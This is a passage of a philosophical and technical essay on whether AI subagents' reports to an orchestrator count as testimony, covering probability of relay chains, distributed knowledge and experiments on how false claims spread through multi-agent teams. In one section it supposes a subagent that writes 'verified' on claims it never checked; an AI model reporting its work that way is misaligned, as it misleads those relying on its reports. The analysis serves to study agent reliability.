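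On Almotahari's account, cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their hearers, which is a form of respect, and their hearers owe them the same respect in return. Almotahari argues that nobody owes a language model this respect, so models do not have it and cannot make assertions. Almotahari also presents the obvious reply that a speaker's attitudes may play no part in how hearers gain knowledge. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller compared an airport announcement by an employee with the same announcement by a computer, and held that passengers learn from both in the same way. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks that a traveller who learns that an announcement is automated still has her grounds for believing it.

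The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* raises the related objection that how a reader should respond to a text depends on the process that produced it, even if a different process could have produced the same words. This applies to the identical reports of subagents A to D, but the orchestrator can take the process into account only if something in its context reveals it.

These arguments give good reasons not to call subagents testifiers in the full human sense, but they don't show that nobody can learn from subagents. Some philosophers therefore look for a separate category. Freiman proposes "AI-testimony", which is output that states something, that no human was directly involved in producing, and that seems to its audience like human speech. Subagent reports meet the first two conditions, but the third depends on how output seems to people, and an orchestrator is not a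 person. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony and considers "quasi-testimony" unnecessary. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers when that helps answer a question, without claiming that they are.

### A diagnostic system and a disbelieving teacher

In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio (2025) argues that AI systems can testify without having beliefs. He imagines HealthBot-X, a diagnostic system trained on medical literature and patient records. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist has found the cause. When his partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history, the system suggests that he might have stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an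 antibody test. Tom's doctors form beliefs about his condition from this output alone and then confirm the diagnosis.

According to Baggio, HealthBot-X is to the doctors what Stella is to her pupils. Each conveys information without believing it, and its audience accepts the information because the source seems competent. They could even swap roles, since HealthBot-X could teach evolution from sound sources, and Stella could diagnose Tom if she could work with the medical data as the system does. Baggio concludes that if Stella's pupils learn from her, the doctors also learn from HealthBot-X.

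A critic might say that the doctors learn the diagnosis from the antibody test, not from the system. Baggio replies that they would probably not have thought of the test without the system. This shows that the system was useful, but not that the doctors knew the diagnosis before they tested for it. Baggio adds that the output gives them a basic understanding, which the test then deepens. But a doctor can understand why a disorder would explain the symptoms and still be wrong in thinking the patient has it. The example would be stronger if the doctors could have known the diagnosis without the test.

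The comparison with Stella has a larger gap. She lacks one belief, but her beliefs about the evidence and her duty as a teacher keep her lesson accurate. If she found out that a library book was unreliable, she would stop using it. HealthBot-X has no beliefs, so something else must explain its accuracy, and Baggio stipulates that the system is reliable. He relies on the same assumption to answer the objection that the doctors gain no knowledge. His parallel therefore supports the conditional conclusion that if a system is as dependable as Stella, its lack of belief need not prevent people from learning from it.

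A developer can test whether a subagent is dependable in this way without settling whether it has beliefs. The developer could put an outdated or discredited inspection report among the search results and see whether the subagent avoids it. Subagent A might pass because it chose its source with care, but Subagent B would probably fail because it used the first page it found.

Baggio also argues that AI can originate knowledge as well as pass it on. His best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Biologists knew the physical principles behind protein folding, but in practice they could not work out many of the structures AlphaFold predicted. This is good evidence that a machine can be the starting point for new human knowledge. It is weaker evidence for AI testimony, because AlphaFold returns a predicted structure and doesn't tell anyone anything.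 Someone who regards all AI systems as instruments can easily accept the example.

Standards like Baggio's allow people to grade a subagent's reports, but they don't distinguish testimony from instrument readings. Baggio answers the objection that machines cannot be open to criticism by comparing them to hearts. Nobody holds a heart responsible, yet a doctor can say whether it pumps blood normally and reliably. People can likewise assess whether HealthBot-X gives accurate information, but a driver can assess a fuel gauge in the same way. Baggio adds that a source's competence must come from learning processes that reliably track the truth, which excludes the gauge. This requirement would not exclude an image classifier that has learned to switch on a red lamp when a scan shows a tumour, and it would be odd to say that the lamp testifies.

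### The reader as the first to know

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) denies that language models form beliefs or weigh evidence. If this is right, no subagent or orchestrator knows anything, because knowledge requires belief. The orchestrator therefore does not learn the load limit from any of the four subagents, including A. Apart from the people whose work the subagents used, the first person who could know the limit would be whoever reads the final answer.

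Suppose a dispatcher learns that the limit is 18 tonnes by reading an answer from an orchestrator that did not know it. Either the orchestrator testified, and the dispatcher learned from a speaker that lacked knowledge, or it did not testify, and she used its answer as an instrument reading. The same would be true whenever a person learns from such a team, and the speaker-knowledge requirement could never be met.

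The first-link principle is easier to defend. If the figure came from subagent A, a defender can say that the engineer's knowledge reached the dispatcher through the models, much as a letter reaches its reader through the post. The comparison is imperfect because the models, unlike the post, chose a document, took one number from it and rewrote the sentence around it. If the figure came from subagent D's calculation, no engineer had worked it out, and the dispatcher would be the first person to know it.

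She would also struggle to judge the answer, since she sees even less of the work than the orchestrator did. For her belief to be safe, an error must be unlikely at every step from the search to the final wording. In another talk at UC Irvine, Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs people form from AI outputs are not safe. He drew on image classifiers that make mistakes when someone alters an image too slightly for people to notice, so his evidence doesn't directly measure the safety of a report about a bridge. But the dispatcher may have information that never entered the models' contexts, such as a new sign she saw at the bridge.

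Sometimes no person reads the answer. If routing software automatically sends the lorry across the bridge, nobody has learned the limit from the team on the no-belief view, but the lorry's safety still depends on whether the figure is right.

If models do have beliefs, the disputes about human speakers apply to them directly. Subagent A could know the limit and pass that knowledge to the orchestrator, which could pass it to the dispatcher. If D accepted its own calculation, it could be the first to know the result. A subagent that reported 18 tonnes while believing that the limit was 12 would have a belief gap in the literal sense. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts, which would make them capable of testimony. Belief alone would not establish that capacity, since Sparrow and Flenady could still deny that a model with beliefs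 is responsible for what it says. A subagent could also believe a page that it had never assessed, so its report could still be unchecked hearsay.

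## What probability and logic say about chains of reports

Whatever one calls a subagent's report, the probability that its claim is true when it reaches the orchestrator depends on whether the subagents only relayed the claim or also brought in new evidence, combined reports or checked them. The examples use invented numbers and a yes-or-no claim, that the bridge can carry the lorry.

### What a relay can preserve

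In information theory, the mutual information between two things, written *I*, is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let *U* be the fact about the bridge, *X* a document about it, and *Y* a report that a subagent writes from that document alone. The data-processing inequality then holds:

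*I*(*U*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*U*; *X*)

The report cannot carry more information about the bridge than the document does. A perfect copy carries the same amount, and so does a summary that omits only irrelevant details. A noisy relay carries less, and *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys ways to calculate how much less.

For a yes-or-no claim the calculation is short, given four assumptions:

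- Both answers are equally likely at the outset.
- The source is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true.
- Each relay passes on the answer it receives with probability *f*, and otherwise reverses it.
- Errors at different steps are independent.

A relay's report is right if the relay faithfully copied a right answer or reversed a wrong one. It follows that each relay multiplies the chain's lead over a coin toss by 2*f* − 1. After *n* relays, the last report is right with probability

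1/2 + 1/2 (2*r* − 1)(2*f* − 1)ⁿ

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses the same rule for messages between agents. If the source is right 95% of the time and each of five relays passes the message on faithfully 97% of the time, the final report is right about 83% of the time.

| Number of relays | Last report is right | Last report is right and no step went wrong |
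|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.923 | 0.922 |
| 2 | 0.898 | 0.894 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| 10 | 0.742 | 0.701 |
| 20 | 0.631 | 0.517 |

If knowledge required a probability of at least 0.9, the first relay would meet the standard and the second would not, even though the second had no particular reason for doubt. The sufficiency principle would fail at that step.

The two columns of probabilities differ because errors can cancel out. After five relays, about 1.4% of reports are right only because a later error reversed an earlier one, and after twenty relays about 11% are. Such a report is true by accident, so the orchestrator does not gain knowledge from it. Errors rarely cancel out when the claim is a number, because a second copying error seldom restores the original figure.

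Copying a claim more accurately does not correct errors in its source. If every relay is perfect, a source that errs 5% of the time leaves the orchestrator wrong 5% of the time, however many agents handle the claim. Zeng (2026) found in *Faithful, Not Corrective* that relays mostly pass on planted errors.

A language model, however, also draws on its trained knowledge, which may contain information about the bridge that the document lacks. A subagent might recognise that "180 tonnes" is a misprint for 18 and correct it, but it might also replace a correct new figure with an outdated one. Suppose 95% of the claims it receives are true, and it repairs 40% of the false ones. If it spoils 1% of the true ones, about 96% of its reports are true, but if it spoils 3%, only about 94% are. True claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so to improve accuracy overall, the subagent must repair false claims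 at more than 19 times the rate at which it spoils true ones.

### Information and knowledge

The data-processing inequality resembles the argument that nobody can give away what they do not have, but it concerns information, which speakers can pass on without knowing that what they say is true. For example, the inequality holds for Stella's lesson on evolution, although she does not believe what she teaches.

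The inequality also holds for subagent D, which calculates the load limit from tables. Information theory does not measure the work of calculation, so if the tables determine the limit, they already contain the information, even if nobody has worked it out. A subagent can therefore produce knowledge that nobody had before without violating the inequality. At most, the inequality supports something like the distributed-support principle, on which the materials for the knowledge must come from somewhere. Even this support is missing in the case of Horvath's speaker, whose statement makes itself true. The inequality does not apply there because the fact depends on the report.

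*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to whole teams. Let *C* be everything in a single agent's context, and *M* the messages a team would write from the same material. An agent with *C* could write those messages itself and then answer as the team would, so the best possible accuracy from *C* is at least as high as that from *M*.

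This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the team has no other source of information. In practice, developers often use subagents because one of these assumptions fails. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model agents that make more errors as their context fills up, and find that handing work to a fresh agent helps once it avoids more errors than the handoff causes. *PACE* (2026) lists further exceptions, including tasks that need separate contexts or several external tools working in parallel. A subagent that opens a document the orchestrator never had also brings in new evidence, which the inequality does not limit.

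### Two reports that agree

Suppose two subagents check whether the bridge can carry the lorry, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Whichever answer is true, each subagent is right 90% of the time, independently of whether the other is right. Both report that the bridge can carry the lorry. Each report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so together they make the odds 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.988. If the orchestrator needs a probability of 0.95 before it acts, the two reports are enough, but either one alone would give only 0.9.

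If the second subagent copied the first, it would have agreed whether the first was right or wrong, so its report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.90. An orchestrator that mistook the copy for independent evidence would calculate an error rate of about 1 in 82, when the actual rate is 1 in 10.

Most real pairs fall in between. Liu and colleagues model this by assuming that two agents are right or wrong together with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. In the example, when both agents agree, the probability that they are right is about 0.967 if ρ is 0.2 and 0.940 if ρ is 0.5. It falls to 0.924 if ρ is 0.68, roughly the error correlation that *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports for agents running on the same model.

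Using models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. When errors are correlated, a formula that assumes independence makes the orchestrator overconfident. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method.

If a probability of 0.95 were enough for knowledge, two independent subagents could give the orchestrator knowledge that neither of them had. A defender of transmission could reply that the orchestrator infers the claim from the subagents' agreement rather than taking either one's word for it.

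### What a check adds

Passing a check supports a claim only if true claims pass more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of claims are true, and a check accepts 95% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it accepts 760 true ones and 20 false ones, so an accepted claim is true with probability 760/780, or about 0.974. The check also rejects 40 true claims, which the orchestrator does not receive if only accepted claims are passed on.

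If a subagent writes "verified" on every claim, the label appears on all 800 true claims and all 200 false ones, so a labelled claim is still true with probability 0.8. Like the almost-liar Jill, the subagent gives the same report whether the claim is true or false. If it runs the check half the time and otherwise attaches the label without checking, the probability that a labelled claim is true is about 0.876.

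These results follow from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. Let *b* be the probability that the claim is false divided by the probability that it is true, before the evidence comes in. Let *x* be the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is false, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is true. After the evidence, the claim has probability

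1/(1 + *bx*)

For the real check, *b* is 0.2/0.8 and *x* is 0.10/0.95. For the empty label, *x* is 1, so the probability does not change. A second check with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the probability from 0.974 to about 0.997. If the second check made exactly the same mistakes as the first, the probability would stay at 0.974.

Some checks go back to the source, while others only reconsider the reports. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) distinguishes errors that remain even when a planner makes the best possible use of its information from errors the planner adds by using that information badly. Thinking further about the same reports can reduce only the added errors, and reducing the rest requires new information from the sources.

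They illustrate this with eight scheduling problems. A planning agent that had only the reports solved five. A reviewing agent with the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the underlying records got all eight. The planner had already made the best possible use of the reports, so the first reviewer could not improve on its plans. Rereading the reports could have helped if the planner had made an arithmetic mistake.

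### Conclusions that no subagent reported

An orchestrator can also combine reports on different points. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a claim if someone who knew everything each member knows would know the claim.

For example, suppose one subagent knows *p*, that the inspector put the bridge in class 3, and another knows that *p* implies *q*, because every class 3 bridge can carry 18 tonnes. Neither knows *q*, that this bridge can carry 18 tonnes, but the orchestrator infers it from their reports. Halpern and Moses call this kind of step fact discovery. Their example is deadlock, in which programs on a network are all waiting for one another. No single program may have enough information to detect the deadlock, but a detection algorithm can do so by combining their information.

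The orchestrator now knows that *q*, which nobody knew before, because it inferred *q* from the subagents' reports. Each subagent knew what it reported, and neither told the orchestrator that *q*, so the case is not a counterexample to any principle about testimony. Testimony would have generated the knowledge only if a subagent had told the orchestrator that *q* without knowing it, as Mr. Jones did with the fossil. A philosopher who denies that testimony can generate knowledge can still accept that teams of agents make discoveries. If the orchestrator then tells a dispatcher that *q*, it is the first link in an ordinary chain of transmission.

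According to *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023), a group can know only what is distributed knowledge among its members. This sounds like Burge's distributed-support principle, but distributed knowledge requires each member to know their own piece. René, who thinks the football match is an illusion, does not know the score, so he and John have no distributed knowledge of it. His case fits Burge's principle only if the materials for knowledge include evidence that nobody believes.

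*Learning What Others Know* (2021) explains that a group can make a plain fact, such as a load limit, common knowledge by sharing information if and only if the group has distributed knowledge of it. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) But *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) calls it a misconception that communication lets a group learn whatever it has distributed knowledge of. For example, a group may have distributed knowledge that "the bridge can carry the lorry and the orchestrator does not know it", but this statement becomes false if the members share what they know with the orchestrator.

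In practice, subagents more often fail to share the right information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents who must find out whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If all combinations are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the probability of a match at 50%. They learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities and must exchange the types to settle the question. Probabilities would be enough if the agents had independent evidence about a single fact, as the two subagents that agreed about the bridge did. An orchestrator that asks only for conclusions and confidence levels can therefore miss what its subagents jointly know.

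The orchestrator can also shorten a subagent's report by specifying which information is needed. If a subagent holds a table of 64 yes-or-no entries and the request doesn't identify the relevant one, the subagent may have to send all 64. Once the orchestrator has identified the entry, which takes six bits, the subagent can answer with one bit.

Even when an inference is valid, a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises is exposed to the risk of error in each. If *p* and "*p* implies *q*" each have a probability of 0.95 and are independent, the probability that both are true is about 0.90. For ten such premises, it is about 0.60. Each extra premise that a conclusion needs therefore weakens its support, whereas independent reports that support the same claim make it more probable.

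### Partial belief

Jäger and Shackel argue that testimony alone can bring a hearer to a threshold that nobody in the chain had reached. They assume that knowing a claim requires, among other things, believing it to at least a certain degree, for example 4/5. A hearer initially believes a claim to degree 8/11, or about 0.73. A speaker who believes it to degree 3/5 says that it is true, and the hearer also learns how confident the speaker is. The hearer takes 3/5 as the chance that the speaker is right, whichever answer is true. Then *b* is 3/8 and *x* is 2/3, so the hearer's new degree of belief is 1/(1 + 1/4), or exactly 4/5, which meets the threshold.

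The same rule counts against the sufficiency principle. Suppose the speaker believes the claim to degree 0.9, well above the threshold, but the hearer initially thinks it five times as likely to be false as true. After updating correctly, the hearer believes it only to degree 0.64. The speaker would have to believe it to degree 20/21 or more to bring this hearer to 4/5.

The arithmetic is right and does not depend on a low threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, a hearer at 0.95 who listens to a speaker at 0.9 ends up at about 0.994. The calculation is the same as for two agreeing reports, with the hearer's earlier opinion in place of one report. The hearer's odds of 8 to 3 and the speaker's odds of 3 to 2 multiply to 4 to 1. The gain is real only if the two opinions rest on separate evidence. If the orchestrator and its subagent are copies of one model, and both opinions come from its training,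 multiplying the odds counts the same evidence twice.

A defender of transmission can also reply that the hearer's knowledge is only partly testimonial, like Bill's in the case of Judy and Trudy. Even if that is right, Jäger and Shackel have shown that a report can help produce knowledge that nobody in the chain had, provided the hearer meets the other conditions for knowledge, which a high degree of belief does not guarantee.

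### The lottery ticket

Suppose a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Before the draw, a given ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, which is higher than any probability in the bridge examples. Yet *Lotteries, knowledge, and inconsistent belief* reports that philosophers widely agree that the ticket's holder does not know it will lose, though the paper itself takes the opposite view.

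One argument for the majority view is that the holder has the same evidence about every ticket. Suppose ticket 1,000 is going to win. If high probability were enough for knowledge, the holder would know that each of the other 999 tickets will lose, and could deduce the winner before the draw. Another is that the holder's evidence doesn't depend on the result, since the odds would have been the same if the ticket had been about to win. A newspaper's report of the winning number does depend on the result, because if the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number.

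Similarly, suppose a subagent reports that the bridge can carry the lorry, and its only evidence is that 999 in 1,000 bridges on main roads can. Its report is very probably true, but it would have written the same about a weak bridge. A subagent that reads the inspection report may misread it, but what it writes depends on the condition of this bridge. If high probability is not enough for knowledge, an orchestrator with a probability of 0.988 may or may not know that the bridge can carry the lorry, depending on the kind of evidence its subagents used.

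A dispatcher planning a single trip may need only the probability, but a team that always answers from the statistic will approve every weak bridge it is asked about.

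## Experiments on claims passed between models

The calculations about the bridge used invented rates for how often subagents copy, check and repair claims. Several experiments have measured such rates with real language models. Researchers give a team of models a claim, often a false one, and compare the team's output with the original claim or with a correct answer.

None of these experiments measures knowledge directly, because an output may be correct by luck. Tests of copying are relevant to the view that testimony transmits knowledge, since knowledge can pass along a chain only if the claim arrives. Tests in which a team's final answer is more accurate than the reports it received are relevant to the view that testimony generates knowledge, although the team may instead have reasoned its way to the answer or drawn on what a model learned in training.

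### Whether a claim keeps its meaning

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) sent claims through five agents in a row. They took the claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and chose only those that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each agent was a fresh call to a model that saw only the previous agent's text and had to write a concise "verified" summary for the next. The agents received no evidence, so they could check a claim only against what they had learned in training.

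The five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one version of the test, Cao and Dou used the same model in all five places, and repeated this with each model. In the other, the five models followed one another in a fixed order. They then reran both versions with provenance attached. Each agent received a structured record containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence and the history of its transmission, and had to return the claim and the record in the same format.

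Cao and Dou compared each output with the original claim by using a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. They classed an output as equivalent if it and the original implied each other, and as expanded if it implied the original but added something. The table gives the results after the fifth agent.

| Output compared with the original claim | Same model, text only | Same model, with provenance | Five models, text only | Five models, with provenance |
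|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Keeps only part of it | 3.87% | 0.04% | 6.73% | 0.13% |
| Contradicts it | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Neither keeps nor contradicts it | 7.43% | 0.95% | 12.33% | 1.40% |

The losses varied from one handoff to the next, unlike in the simple formula for a chain of relays. When one model filled every place, the first agent changed about 25% of the claims, and the next four together added only 12 percentage points. In the mixed chain, 79% of the claims were still equivalent after three agents, but only 42% were after Mistral 7B wrote the fourth summary. Because the order never varied, the experiment cannot separate Mistral's tendencies from the effect of coming fourth. A developer who measures the loss at one handoff cannot safely assume the same loss at the next.

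These percentages measure how faithfully agents repeated claims, not whether the claims were true. An agent that contradicted an unsupported claim may have been right, since the claim may have been false. No agent in these chains knew the claims to be true, so none had knowledge to pass on. The results suggest how often a claim would reach the end of a chain intact if the first agent did know it, but this is an extrapolation, because models may copy familiar truths more faithfully than doubtful statements.

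The effect of provenance is large, but the test also changed the format. An agent with text alone had to write a summary, whereas an agent with a record could copy the claim from a separate field. A control group that received the same format without the source, evidence and status would show how much of the gain came from the format. Cao and Dou leave measuring each component's contribution to later work.

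At the fourth step of the mixed chain, only 64.60% of Mistral's outputs kept the whole record intact. At the fifth step the figure was 99.93%. The test compared each agent's record with the one it had just received, so the last agent could pass by copying a damaged record, without restoring what Mistral had lost.

The support status may be the most useful part of a record for an orchestrator. A note that evidence is lacking is a defeater, which a plain summary would probably omit. However, the experiment ended with the fifth summary and did not test whether the status affects how a model acts on the claim.

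### What later agents repair and remove

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains in which later agents could also improve an answer. The researchers used larger models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B) and gave each agent the original question and everything the earlier agents had written. The 500 chains of two or three agents covered ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The researchers split every answer into single claims and gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, which is higher when a set of reference facts and a judging model support the claims less.

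In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall because an agent lowers the hallucination score by deleting doubtful claims, and it may also delete true claims or make them vaguer.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected an unsupported claim in 35.2% of these transitions, weakened one in 19.4%, and deleted one in 11.4%. The unsupported claim survived in 21.3% and got worse in 7.3%. In the 3.8% of transitions that involved a harmful change to a true claim, the next agent spoiled the claim or needlessly removed it. These percentages are shares of all transitions, so readers cannot calculate from them what proportion of all true claims the agents spoiled. A developer would need that proportion to work out whether an extra agent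 makes the reports more accurate overall.

The improvement is hard to attribute to the chain itself. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third, because LLaMA's average score matches that of the last agent in the three-agent chains to six decimal places. LLaMA may make fewer unsupported claims in any position. A separate test of all six orders partly supports this. Chains that ended with LLaMA had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. But GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it wrote first, so seeing earlier answers seems to have helped too.

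Retrieving documents improved accuracy more than rewriting did. A single model with retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815 in one comparison and 0.798 in another, both above the three-agent chain's 0.769. This fits the theoretical point that agents that only reconsider earlier reports can add no information beyond what they learned in training.

The corrected claims are this study's closest example of knowledge generation, because the final answer states correctly what the first report got wrong. But an agent that corrects a claim about photosynthesis has probably drawn on its training. If models can know things, that agent may have known the truth before it wrote the correction, and a reader who learns from it would then be learning from a speaker who knows.

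### Where a check can still catch an error

A false claim becomes harder to recognise once other agents have built on it. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured this in a financial pipeline with four agents. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, which the other three agents do not see. An analyst then calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency.

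Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures across 140 questions after the researcher's step. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. In their illustration, the figure for a company's costs changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound.

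Two detectors then examined the report at every stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to any documents, and a program compared the numbers with reference material, including the researcher's original output.

| Report examined | GPT-4o flagged the error | Number matching flagged it | At least one flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
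| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most at the analyst's step. A reader can compare a raw figure directly with a filing, but to check a growth rate must first work out which figures produced it. Detection changed little at the reviewer's step, because a reviewer without the filings can only check whether the report is internally consistent.

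In the final report, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) were missed by both detectors. In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar ran all four agents on Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted how many altered figures remained at the end. Without checks, 60.7% remained. A check after the last agent reduced this to 58.4%, and checks at every handoff reduced it to 16.2%.

The 23.7% is the share of errors that two detectors missed in one pipeline, and the 58.4% is the share that stayed in the report in another, whether or not a check noticed them, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. Some of the errors in the 23.7% may have done no harm, because a detector also fails to flag a figure that has dropped out of the text. In the Gemini pipeline without checks, about 39% of the altered figures disappeared.

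Singh and Pawar's comparison does not quite establish their conclusion that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The checks at handoffs passed corrections to the next agent, but the final check could correct nothing because no agent came after it. A fairer test would let the final check send the report back for revision. Stronger evidence for checking early comes from the first handoff, where the check caught 75.4% of the errors while they were still plain figures.

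The third check caught only 10.7%, from which Singh and Pawar infer that 89.3% of errors escape at that point. However, the 10.7% appears to be a share of all 346 errors, and the earlier checks had already helped reduce the errors remaining to 24.6%. If so, the third check caught roughly two in five of those that were left. It still added little, because the three checks use the same reference numbers and mostly find the same errors. Together they caught 76.9%, barely more than the first alone.

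A developer could not copy these checks directly into an ordinary agent team, because they compared each number with a reference value, and an orchestrator that had the bridge's correct load limit would not need to ask for it. The nearest practical version would compare a subagent's figure with the document the subagent opened. That would catch a misread 16, but not an error in the inspection report itself. Checks with the 2% tolerance used here would also miss very small errors, and errors in real runs may differ from planted ones in other ways.

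In 87 of the 266 cases where an error was caught, the next agent removed the wrong figure but did not replace it with the right one. Even so, 68.6% of reports had no planted errors with checks at handoffs, compared with 20.0% with the final check. The reports' rating for internal consistency fell from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, partly because of the missing figures. The model rating the reports did not have the true figures, so a fluent report based on a false number could score higher than an accurate report with a number missing.

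### Judging a report by its content

Most orchestrators have no reference answers, so they can only check reports for plausibility. Singh and Pawar tested how well this works by having several models look for the altered figures in the researcher's report. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%. All four did better with altered percentages than with dollar amounts, since $71.2 billion is a plausible cost for a large company. Likewise, a load limit of 22 tonnes is as believable as one of 18. The study does not report how often these models flagged correct figures, so it is unclear how much an orchestrator could rely on their flags.

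In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) examined teams in which every agent is honest but some have read something false. They collected 1,142 questions on common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment, and had a model write passages that pointed to wrong answers. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A relevant false passage lowered a single model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by at most 6 points, so the false content misled the models rather than the extra text.

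In the team experiments, three copies of a model discussed a question for up to five turns after one, two or all three of them had read the false passage. Becker and colleagues compared each discussion with a vote among three copies that had read the same passages but never communicated. This comparison matters because two copies that haven't read the false passage can outvote one that has, without detecting any mistake. When only one copy had read it, discussion was never significantly better than the vote without discussion, and on the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse when the copies voted at the end.

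When most of the agents had read the false passage, discussion beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, or 29 if the last speaker's answer counted as the team's, although Llama gained in fewer of the tests than the other two models. This is some evidence that a team can recover a correct answer that most of its members have lost. It is weaker evidence that discussion creates knowledge, because the models could often answer the questions before anyone misled them, so they had probably learned the answers in training. Teams in which everyone had read the false passage still scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed model.

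The receivers responded differently to true and false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage brought the team 48% to 81% of the benefit of informing all three, while giving one agent a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the damage of misinforming all three. The gap was smaller on the factual questions and absent for one model. But the agents may have favoured true passages because these agreed with what they could work out themselves, not because they recognised better evidence. An orchestrator that knows nothing about a particular bridge would have no answer of its own to compare with a subagent's claim.

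Speaking order also affected what the agents accepted, though it has nothing to do with evidence. When a misinformed agent spoke last, the others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. An orchestrator that reads its reports one after another might show a similar effect, which a developer could test by shuffling the reports.

Becker and colleagues tested a one-sentence warning telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under the last-speaker rule. When the passage was true, it caused no significant loss under voting. They also tested an additional agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the others had stated their answers. This never raised accuracy, and it lowered accuracy on the moral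 questions for two of the models. These debates used only passages that two judging models had confirmed as misleading, so an ordinary mistake on a web page would probably do less damage.

### Judging a report by its source

An orchestrator that cannot check a claim might still be able to judge how reliable its source is. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a record of their peers' past answers. A model had to solve mathematics or programming problems after seeing two peers' answers. Over five earlier rounds, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong.

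To test whether the models relied on this history, Zhou and colleagues reversed the peers' roles at the last moment, so that the peer with the perfect record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But when the peers also showed their reasoning, the accuracy of two small trained models changed by only 1 to 5 percentage points. The models were evidently comparing the current answers and not using the record. That is not always a mistake, since good reasoning can be better evidence than a good record, but it means that putting a subagent's record in an orchestrator's prompt does not ensure that the orchestrator uses it.

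When both peers were wrong, the models usually followed them. Qwen 2.5-3B got 64.9% of the mathematics problems right when trained to solve them alone. The version trained to consult its peers' answers got 73.0% right in the ordinary test but only 5.4% when both peers were wrong, though it could probably have solved many of those problems without help. If an orchestrator behaves like this, subagents that agree on a falsehood can keep it from knowledge it could have reached by itself.

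The models did better when they judged their peers before seeing the new problem. A model first read only the history and described how reliable each peer was, then read the problem and the new answers alongside that description. This raised Qwen's accuracy on the programming problems from 50.0% to 75.7% without further training, when the peers gave answers but no reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also report nearly perfect results for frontier models. Such scores are easier to reach on this task because one peer is always right and a model only has to identify it, whereas real subagents are seldom so consistent.

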